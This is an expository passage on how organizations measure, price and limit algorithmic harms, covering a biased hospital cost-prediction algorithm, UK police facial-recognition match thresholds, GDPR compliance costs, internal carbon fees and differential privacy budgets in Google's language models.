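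Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm selected automatically. To estimate what this share would be without the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the healthiest selected white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff until no such swap remained. The share rose to 46.5 percent.

They also tested changing the label as a remedy. They trained one model to predict costs and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent under the first model and 26.7 percent under the second. The second figure is still well short of 46.5 percent, but changing the label required only data that the hospital already had.

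*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the study covered one algorithm at one medical center. But the algorithm's developer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients. The developer and the researchers combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

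The number of diagnosed chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count will still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care.

The same 2026 paper suggests that data scientists may not have realized how much unequal access would distort a label based on cost. This would be an interpretive deficit, because the developer had data on both costs and diagnoses. Alternatively, an insurer that runs such a program to reduce its spending may want to find expensive patients. Cost would then be the right label for the insurer's purpose, and the mistake would be calling the result a measure of need. The developer's cooperation fits the first explanation better, although by then the developer also had its reputation to protect.

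### Rules and practice since 2019

In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. One well-known example, a formula for kidney function, included an adjustment implying that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. The adjustment could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. Doctors can remove race from such a formula, but the spending algorithm had never used race.

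A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act went further and forbade health care providers and insurers that receive federal money to discriminate through decision tools. It also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This second requirement might not cover a tool that used only billing history, though the ban would still apply to it.

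Researchers have paid more attention to labels. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. Answering that question carefully could have exposed the problem with costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible labels on a small sample. The researchers used it to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in the records of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of their data.

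*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that when a label is biased, extra information can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting what the label stands for. For example, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic may improve predictions of cost while having little to do with illness. A team that judged the model by how accurately it predicted cost would keep distance as an input.

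### The police match threshold

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, and do so around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. The software compares it with the photographs and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. A trained operator examines the results, and an investigating officer is supposed to look for other evidence before acting on them.

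A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested this trade-off on the Cognitec algorithm the police were using. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches with pictures of 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images. The table shows how often the algorithm found people who were in the database and how often it returned a false match for someone who was not.

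| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all groups | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

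At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of false matches was 4.0 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 0.04 percent for white people. People under 42 also had more false matches than older people. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their exact rate is uncertain, but the difference between them and Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because police once photographed them. Most people who are falsely matched belong to the same group as the person police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9 percent of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7, although they account for only about 1 percent of the arrests. The real figure is probably lower, because the test database held equal numbers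 of each group and the real one presumably contains far fewer Black women than white men.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025), a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias. It also recorded the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

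The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police were using. But according to the Home Office summary, the algorithm at the police's operational setting found the right person in over 99 percent of test searches for people in the database. It did not reach that rate at thresholds of 0.85 or 0.9 in the laboratory's test, which supports the account that the police returned to a lower setting.

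The chiefs had a clear report, recognized the problem without needing a translator between engineers and managers, and briefly fixed it. The people who might have made them keep the fix did not know about the bias. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) said that the UK's data protection regulator had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

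### How many of the lost leads were real

A possible match counts as a lead whether or not it is the right person, so the leads the police forces lost could have included many real suspects as well as false matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 of every 100 correct matches, but the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. In a blurred picture from a security camera, even the right person may get a low score, and a strict threshold will then remove them.

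To find out, the police would have had to follow up a sample of matches and record how many were correct. They could also have tried an intermediate threshold. On the test pictures, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 eliminated more than 90 percent of the false matches and less than 2 percent of the correct ones.

The forces had a reasonable case for a lower threshold, because a missed match can leave a crime unsolved and a trained operator can reject a false one. The stricter setting of 0.9 was also biased. At that setting, the algorithm found 98 percent of the Asian people in the database, 91 percent of the white people and 87 percent of the Black people. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. APCC (2025), which represents the commissioners who oversee police forces, attributed the absence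 of known harm more to luck than to design.

Much of this case depends on the human checks, which the police inspectorate found unreliable in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A year earlier, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search for a suspect's face before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

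CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. Judged by leads, this is an improvement on 56 percent, but a lower match threshold would also raise the figure. The inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches, which makes it harder to learn how many matches were correct.

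The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and planned to introduce it in 2026. It says police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Someone will still have to choose the setting, and forces may complain about that one too. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the data protection regulator called on forces to follow its audit recommendations. In November the government published its response to a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of the technology.

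### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr described this kind of mistake in his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. An orphanage whose budget depends on the number of children it houses has a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr partly blamed managers' fascination with objective measures, which leads them to reward whatever is easy to count. He also allowed for hypocrisy, in which an organization gets the behavior it wants while claiming to want something else. An insurer that claimed to be measuring need when it meant to measure cost would be an example.

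Machine learning makes the mistake more rigid. A professor promoted for research may still teach well out of pride or affection for students, but a model trained to predict health care costs uses information about illness only to the extent that it helps predict those costs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom, whose model explains why workers neglect duties that nobody measures, also worked out how strongly an employer should reward the duty that it can measure. If the worker does not mind uncertain pay, the best reward for another hour on the measured task is

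B₁ − s × B₂.

Here B₁ is what that hour is worth to the employer, B₂ is what an hour on the unmeasured task is worth, and s is how many hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one.

Suppose a police analyst searches for faces, which produces a count of leads, and also checks the matches, which nobody counts. An extra hour of searching is worth £40 to the force and an hour of checking £60. If each extra hour of searching takes half an hour away from checking, the best reward is

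40 − 0.5 × 60 = £10 an hour.

If it takes 0.8 hours away, the result is −£8. The force should then pay no bonus for searching.

These values are what the work is worth to the employer, which is a serious limitation when the harm falls on someone else. A poor check mostly harms the stranger who is wrongly matched. If the force therefore values an hour of checking at only £10, the best reward in the first case rises from £10 to £35. This contract is rational for the force, but it will lead the analyst to neglect the checks that protect strangers.

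Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can do better by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. For the police, this would mean giving the checks to someone who is not judged by the number of leads. The investigating officer, who makes the second check, is a poor choice because that officer is looking for a suspect.

The model fits the two cases only loosely. There is no evidence that police analysts earned bonuses for leads, and no hospital employee had to neglect one task for another. Kerr's broader point explains the hospital case better, because the choice of label was enough to cause the harm.

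### Missing and misleading signals

The engineers who filtered C4 had no figure for how much African American English they were removing, and having one would have given them something to act on. The hospital did track a figure, spending, but it was misleading because low spending on people who could not get care looked like good health. A stronger incentive to predict spending accurately would not have corrected this.

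Organizations can often fix a missing signal by measuring something new. When they already use a misleading signal, adding a second figure may change little, because people have reasons to keep following the first. The police chiefs had both the laboratory's false-match rates and the number of leads, and when the two conflicted, they relied on the number of leads.

To correct the hospital's signal, the developer only had to choose a label closer to illness, which the program was supposed to be measuring anyway. Nobody had to put a price on discrimination, such as a dollar value for helping one more Black patient.

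Police could make a similar change by counting only the matches that other evidence confirms. They have their own reason to want this figure, because false leads waste officers' time. But it would not show how many innocent people they had questioned before finding the right one. Police would have to count those people separately and break the number down by race and sex. They have less reason to do this, because an unnecessary interview harms the force much less than the person interviewed.

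## Putting a cost on harm through the GDPR and internal carbon fees

An organization loses little when its police officers question the wrong person or its staff keep a stranger's records too long. If that is why such harm continues, regulators or the organizations themselves could try to make it expensive. The GDPR has made holding personal data more expensive since 2018, and a growing number of companies charge their own departments for carbon emissions. Both offer evidence of how far a price on privacy harm or discrimination could work.

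### European firms under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organizations collect, store and use the personal data of people in the European Union. It makes this data more expensive to hold by requiring organizations to secure it, keep records of what they do with it, report breaches and answer requests for deletion.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a paper they revised in February 2026, measured the effect with a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021. They compared about 16,300 firms that used data centers only in Europe with about 16,400 similar firms that used them only in the United States. Storage in the two groups had followed the same trend before the law. By its second year, the European firms were storing 25.7 percent less data, relative to the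 American firms, and using 15.4 percent less computation. (These are differences in logarithms. Converted exactly, they come to about 22.7 and 14.3 percent.)

The European firms may not have deleted any data, since their storage could have just grown more slowly. But they probably did more than clear out unused files, because that would not have reduced their computation.

### How to infer a cost from behavior

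Demirer and colleagues expressed this change as a cost by asking how much more expensive storage would have had to become for firms to behave as they did.

They first needed to know how firms react to ordinary price changes. Cloud prices differ between data centers and change over time, but a firm may also move its data to wherever storage is cheap, which would confuse cause and effect. The researchers therefore used changes in list prices at the data centers each firm had been using ten months earlier. They found that firms use more computation per gigabyte when storage becomes relatively expensive, but only a little more. For software firms the elasticity of substitution, which measures this response, was 0.44. If the relative price of storage rises by 10 percent, computation per gigabyte is then

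1.10^0.44 ≈ 1.04

times what it was, an increase of about 4 percent.

The second step runs the calculation backwards. Suppose that after May 2018 European software firms used 11.5 percent more computation per gigabyte than cloud prices and the American trend would lead one to expect. They would be acting as if storage had become

1.115^(1/0.44) ≈ 1.28

times as expensive, although the cloud provider charged the same as before. The extra 28 percent is the cost that the model attributes to the law. The table gives the estimates by industry.

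| Industry | Data stored | Computation | Cost of data | Total variable production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25.3% | −15.0% | +28.1% | +0.62% |
| Services | −18.0% | −10.0% | +20.3% | +0.16% |
| Manufacturing | −40.4% | −32.2% | +15.3% | +0.08% |

The cost of data rose by 22.4 percent on average. Manufacturers cut their storage most but had the smallest rise in data costs, because the model's cost estimate depends on the balance between data and computation, and they cut both heavily. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total costs rose by well under 1 percent, but across all EU firms in these industries the increase came to 18.1 billion euros a year.

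The method assumes that, without the law, technology would have developed the same way in Europe and the United States. If European firms came to rely less on data for some other reason, the model would count that as a cost of the GDPR. The estimate also depends on managers' beliefs. A manager who overestimates the chance of a fine will store less data, which raises the estimated cost.

Like the price of tin, this cost changed what thousands of firms did without their managers having to understand how a leaked record hurts anyone. But Demirer and colleagues measure it as a cost per gigabyte. At the storage team's rate of 2 cents, a rise of 22.4 percent adds less than half a cent to the monthly cost of keeping a million patients' names and diagnoses.

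The law itself requires protection that matches the risk and strictly limits the use of some data, such as data revealing racial origin, so the real legal cost of holding those diagnoses is probably much higher than the average suggests. However, the cloud records show only how much data each firm stored, not whether the data it gave up was dangerous or harmless. A firm could cut its storage by a quarter without touching its most sensitive records. It could also delete the demographic data it would need to check for discrimination.

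Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals because the GDPR covers only some of their data. That leaves out Google, Meta and Amazon, which hold some of the largest collections of personal data. The researchers also did not try to measure how much privacy Europeans gained, which they say is difficult to quantify. So there is an estimate of the law's cost in euros but none of its benefit.

### When a fine becomes a fee

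A fine under the GDPR can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Most are far smaller. Demirer and colleagues found 1,730 published fines, a quarter of them under 2,000 euros. The total was over 3 billion euros, but two fines, 1.2 billion for Meta and 746 million for Amazon, made up more than half of it. The law applies to more than 20 million firms, so the published fines average only about

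3,000,000,000 / 20,000,000 = 150 euros per firm

over the whole period. That is tiny compared with an estimated cost of 18.1 billion euros a year. Firms must therefore have been responding mostly to other things, such as the work of complying or the fear of an unusually large fine.

Small fines can even backfire. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for parents who picked up their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centers roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had thought of the teachers' patience as a favor they should not abuse, but the fine made them see the extra time as a cheap service they could buy.

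The fall in storage suggests that the GDPR did not have this effect overall, although storage does not measure how often firms break the law. The law also differs from the day-care fine in that a late parent knew the exact charge, whereas a company that breaks the GDPR may pay nothing or a billion euros.

The comparison fits better where a large company can predict a small penalty. Amazon could easily treat the $25 million it paid over Alexa, less than an hour's sales, as a cost of doing business. An engineer who thinks of deletion as a promise to users might come to see it the same way after learning that the company has budgeted for the fine. That is speculation, since the experiment was about parents and not employees, but it is a reason to be careful about attaching a low price to a duty that people already take seriously.

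### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can take away what the company gained instead of setting a larger fine. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo app had kept the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts and used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

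Suppose unlawfully held data adds $30 million to a model's value, and the fine is $5 million. A company that pays the fine and keeps the model is $25 million ahead. If it has to delete the model, it loses that advantage, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate it. Deletion therefore makes it much harder for the company to treat the penalty as a fee.

Deletion does not help with the cases that nobody discovers. If the regulator catches one such company in ten, the expected loss is

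0.1 × (30 + 5) = 3.5 million dollars,

which is still far below the gain. The penalty also depends on the value of the model and not on the harm. Everalbum's models came from one company's photo collection, but a large language model learns from billions of pages and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to destroy one because some of those pages contained personal data that the developer should not have used. Developers who expect this hesitation have less to fear.

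### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may also change which training data is unlawful. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The part that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are not yet law. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the member states agreed on their position on October 21 and that the European Parliament would probably not settle its own until February 2027. The member states and Parliament will then have to negotiate a final text with the Commission.

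The member states' version would let companies develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest". This existing provision allows a company to use data without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh its interest. Many AI developers already rely on it, but Cornelißen notes that lawyers have disputed whether they are allowed to. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states also want to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. They rejected a Commission proposal that would have narrowed the definition of personal data.

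Supporters say the changes would simplify the rules and reduce compliance costs. The privacy group noyb called the AI provision "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). If the provision passes, European developers will face less legal risk when they train on personal data, but the people in the data may be just as exposed to harm.

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package's promised savings come to 5 billion euros by 2029. Lawmakers can weigh that against other economic figures, but they have no comparable number for the privacy that people would lose, just as a company's accounts have none for ethical harm.

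### Whether insurers price AI liability

Unlike a fine, insurance could put a price on a risk before any damage occurs. If an insurer charged $50,000 more a year to cover a risky hiring tool, a manager would learn that the tool was risky without needing to understand why. Insurers have done something similar with fire safety. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they cannot get fire insurance otherwise.

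So far, insurers have mostly moved toward excluding AI from coverage. Allen counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and says state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. But insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that it was still unclear how widely insurers would adopt the standard exclusions for generative AI, and that some might charge an additional premium instead.

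A few specialist insurers already sell explicit cover for AI. CFC added AI to seven kinds of policy in June, and McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reported in September that CFC had also extended its intellectual property policy. Allen puts the limit on such cover at 25 to 50 million dollars per customer.

Insurers have trouble calculating premiums because the losses vary so much. One error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion US dollars to settle a copyright case. A fault in one widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. This is another case of the dispersal problem, since an insurer is even less likely than a company's own managers to have heard about a cache or a data filter.

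Insurance covers privacy harms from AI more reliably than discrimination. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick writes that cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover for AI risks and that many insurers still treat data breaches involving AI as ordinary breaches. Several insurers have put very broad AI exclusions into the employment policies that would normally cover a claim about a biased hiring tool. A company with such an exclusion has to bear the whole loss itself, which may make it more careful, but the exclusion gives it no estimate of how much its own tool is likely to cost it.

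### Fees and notional prices for carbon

Companies have more experience pricing carbon emissions, whose harm also falls mostly on outsiders. According to Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero's *Guidelines for setting a net zero-aligned internal carbon price* (2025), 1,753 companies reported using an internal carbon price in 2024, up from 927 in 2021.

Internal carbon pricing can mean charging departments a fee or using a notional price in planning. Under a fee, a department pays for its emissions out of its budget. If it emits 500 tons of carbon dioxide and the fee is 40 dollars a ton, it has 20,000 dollars less to spend on other things. Planners use a notional price only to compare options. Suppose a gas heating system costs 300,000 dollars less than an electric one but would emit 10,000 tons more over its lifetime. At a notional 50 dollars a ton, planners add 500,000 dollars to the cost of the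 gas system, which makes the electric one look cheaper. No one pays the 500,000 dollars, and an executive who prefers gas can ignore the result.

Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero consider fees much more effective than notional prices. They cite research that found notional prices had materially affected fewer than 5 percent of investment proposals at development banks, and say that Microsoft's fee has helped pay for significant cuts in emissions. Patch deals in carbon credits and BCG is a consultancy, so both may gain when companies collect money for climate projects. Still, it is plausible that managers give more attention to a charge on their own budget.

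In the 2015–16 academic year, Yale University tested carbon fees on its own campus by assigning 20 buildings to different schemes. Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty described the trial in *Lessons from First Campus Carbon-Pricing Scheme* (2017). Some buildings received only information about their emissions, while others also faced a charge of $40 a ton. The buildings that faced a charge used less energy than those that did not. The evidence is useful because every building belonged to the same institution and the university chose which ones would pay. But the trial covered only 20 buildings for a few months, so a mild winter or a broken boiler in one large building could noticeably affect the result.

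Yale then extended a version of the fee that compares each building with the campus average. Suppose emissions fall by 2 percent on average. A building that used to emit 1,000 tons and now emits 950 is 30 tons below its target of 980, and receives

30 × 40 = 1,200 dollars.

A building that went from 1,000 to 1,010 tons pays the same amount. The payments cancel out across the university, as they do when one department sells drink mix to another, but each manager still has a reason to save energy.

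The largest study of companies found weaker effects. Lyu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance*, examined 2,024 listed firms from 2014 to 2021, 697 of which had adopted an internal carbon price. Emissions grew more slowly at adopters over the following two years but did not fall overall. Adopters also became slightly less profitable, and American adopters moved investment away from their more profitable divisions. This suggests that at least some of these prices influenced decisions and were not just publicity.

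These results are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt a carbon price. Firms with formal climate targets were more likely to adopt one, and they might have slowed their emissions anyway. Firms with high direct emissions were also more likely to adopt, which could make a useful policy look ineffective. Lyu and colleagues controlled for many differences between firms, but they could not assign prices at random as Yale did.

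*Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* (2026) covers 57 firms and reports a more optimistic result, that total emissions fell "by 2.677 times" after firms adopted internal carbon pricing. It is unclear what this figure means, because no firm can cut its emissions by more than 100 percent. The larger study is the better guide to what happens at a typical company.

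### What an internal price needs

An internal price needs a unit of harm, a way to count the units, and a budget holder who pays for them. Carbon has all three. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, fuel and electricity bills show roughly how much a building emits, and somebody is responsible for the building's budget.

Companies can agree on the unit and still set different prices. Lyu and colleagues give examples from carmakers in 2021: Volkswagen used about $500 a ton for new cars sold in Europe, Nissan used $194, and Ford used about $32. These prices are management decisions rather than findings about the climate, but departments can still respond to them.

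Companies already measure stored data in gigabytes and charge whoever stores it, but a gigabyte is a poor measure of privacy harm. A charge per person would be better. Suppose the storage team charged one cent a year for each patient whose diagnosis it kept. The records of a million patients would then cost 10,000 dollars a year, compared with 24 cents at the ordinary storage rate. At that price, it would be well worth paying an engineer to spend an afternoon deleting them.

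The rate of one cent is arbitrary, and a diagnosis is more sensitive than a list of favorite songs. A company could set different rates for different kinds of data, as the payments company Klarna does for different sources of carbon. Klarna charges 200 dollars a ton for emissions from its own operations and purchased energy, but 10 dollars for most emissions elsewhere in its supply chain. A harder problem is that combining data can cause more harm than the sum of the separate harms. A list of birth dates and a list of postcodes may each be harmless, but someone who combines them may be able to identify people. Privacy-loss budgets take such combinations into account, but only for published results and trained models.

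The measurement also has to be independent of the team that pays. A department cannot easily hide its electricity use, because the utility sends the bill. But often only the product team knows that it has made another copy of a database, and if the company charges for each copy, the team has a reason not to mention it. Amazon kept finding places that its deletion requests had missed, and a fee based on what teams reported would not have covered those either. An internal privacy fee therefore requires someone outside the team to search for copies.

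Discrimination does not even have an agreed unit. A ton of carbon saved in one building makes up for a ton emitted in another, but hiring one woman does not make up for wrongly rejecting another. If a company charged a team for the gap in hiring rates between men and women, the team could reduce its bill by rejecting more men.

A charge for each mistake avoids that problem. A police force could charge the unit that runs face searches £200 every time officers questioned someone because of a false match. The unit would then have a reason to raise the threshold, and nobody would have to put a price on inequality between groups. But the total charge would be low if mistakes were rare, even if nearly all of them affected Black women, as in the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.85. The force would still have to count mistakes by group and make sure officers logged every search.

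Harm is harder to measure in hiring or lending, because a company rarely learns which of its rejections were mistakes. It is also unclear who should pay the fee, since one team may have collected biased labels, another filtered the data and a third chosen the cutoff. The hospital that used patients' costs to measure their needs had bought its algorithm from another company, so an internal fee at the hospital would not have applied to the people who chose cost as the label.

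Even a well-designed internal fee only moves money between departments, so it costs the company and its owners nothing. It can help managers find the source of a harm they already want to reduce, but it cannot make them want to reduce it. For example, the government was counting on Robodebt's savings, so it had no reason to charge a department for false debts.

Outside pressure often gives firms a reason to set an internal carbon price. Volkswagen based its high carbon price on the penalties it would owe under EU emission rules. Lyu and colleagues found that American firms became less likely to have an internal carbon price after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

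## Numerical limits on privacy loss and on skewed advertising

An organization that cannot put a price on a harm may still be able to measure it and set a limit on it. Computer scientists have devised such a limit for one kind of privacy loss, and Google and the US Census Bureau have used it. For discrimination, the nearest equivalent is a cap on the difference between groups. Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed to meet numerical targets of this kind for its housing ads after the US government sued it.

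### Differential privacy and epsilon

Suppose a village publishes the number of residents with HIV each month. The number is 12 in May and 13 in June, and only one person moved to the village between the two counts. Anyone who knows the newcomer learns their diagnosis, even though the village published only totals.

Larger datasets leak in the same way. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) cites a 2003 proof that anyone can rebuild a confidential database almost exactly if its owner publishes enough accurate statistics from it. The paper also describes how Netflix released its subscribers' film ratings without names in 2006, and researchers identified many of the subscribers by matching the ratings with public reviews on another website.

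Differential privacy is a property of the method used to produce a result, such as a statistic or a trained model. A method has this property if every possible result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person, A the method, and O any set of possible results. Then

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here e is about 2.718, δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When ε is 0, the results cannot depend on anyone's data, and when it is 1, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

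To achieve this, the village would add random noise to its count. The usual method for a single count adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. With an ε of 0.5, the published number is off by 2 on average, so a count of 13 might be published as 11 or 14. The same noise would hardly matter in a city with 12,000 cases.

The table shows what epsilon means for the newcomer if a neighbor knows everyone else's diagnosis and at first thinks the newcomer has a 50 percent chance of having HIV.

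| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Neighbor's highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

Epsilon limits privacy loss even if a neighbor knows everyone else's diagnosis, which few real neighbors do. Abowd and Schmutte stress that this is a worst-case limit, and that the actual loss depends on the data, the published results and what outsiders already know. Because it covers the worst case, the guarantee does not weaken when computers improve or when someone else publishes related data.

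### A budget of 3 shared by two teams

Privacy losses add up. If a company uses the same customers' data twice, with an epsilon of 1 and then of 2, the two factors multiply:

e^1 × e^2 = e^3 ≈ 20.

The total loss is therefore at most 3. (For a long series of uses, more exact accounting can give a lower total than simple addition.)

Suppose the company sets a limit of 3 for each customer. Its analytics team publishes a count with an epsilon of 1, and its modeling team trains a model with the remaining 2. If the analytics team raises its epsilon to 2, the average error in its count falls from 1 to 0.5, but the modeling team is left with 1 and has to add more noise to its training. A third team that wants to use the data has to persuade one of the others to give up some of its epsilon, or ask management to raise the limit.

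This is closer to a price-like signal than a storage charge is, although someone still had to choose the 3. Each team learns that the use of customers' data is scarce, without anyone having to explain how a published count could reveal a diagnosis.

Unlike money, a privacy budget also cannot be earned back once it is used. If the company grants its teams a new budget of 3 every year for the same customers' data, the limit on the total privacy loss reaches 15 after five years, even though each year's report would show that every team had stayed within its budget.

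### The limits Google has set

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, was its first finished product to use differential privacy for a language model. Gboard's models learn from what people type, but the phones do part of the training and send back only proposed changes to the model. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google introduced a Spanish model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022. The guarantee covers everything one user contributes.

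A year later the company had more than twenty such models. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) announced that every future neural language model in Gboard would need a differential privacy guarantee before launch. This requirement gives engineers a reason to care about the limit.

The Gboard team states its limits with a related measure, ρ (rho), which was 0.81 for the Spanish model and between 0.2 and 2 for the later ones. A standard formula converts it:

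ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

If δ is one in ten billion, a rho of 0.81 gives an epsilon of about 9.4, and the rho range of 0.2 to 2 gives epsilons of roughly 4.5 to 15.6. These guarantees are weak by the standard of the village example, but they may still prevent a good deal of harm in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that an epsilon of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone who wants to know whether a person's data was used in training. But they cite experiments in which attackers could not reconstruct the data itself even with higher epsilons.

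In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give its epsilon as at most 2, which looks much stricter than Gboard's limits. But the guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, and not to each person. If someone's online diary fills five sequences, the limit for the whole diary is

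5 × 2 = 10.

The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Two epsilons are therefore comparable only if their guarantees protect the same unit. A manager who saw "2" beside VaultGemma and "9.4" beside the keyboard could easily misjudge which protects a person better.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some passages.

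### What privacy costs in accuracy and computing

Engineers train a model privately by limiting how far any one example can change it, then adding noise to each change. Both steps make it harder for the model to learn. The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy. The scores are percentages on tests of school science, common-sense sentence completion and trivia.

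| Model | ARC-Easy (science) | HellaSwag (completion) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues concluded that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap arises because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, which is older than Gemma 3.

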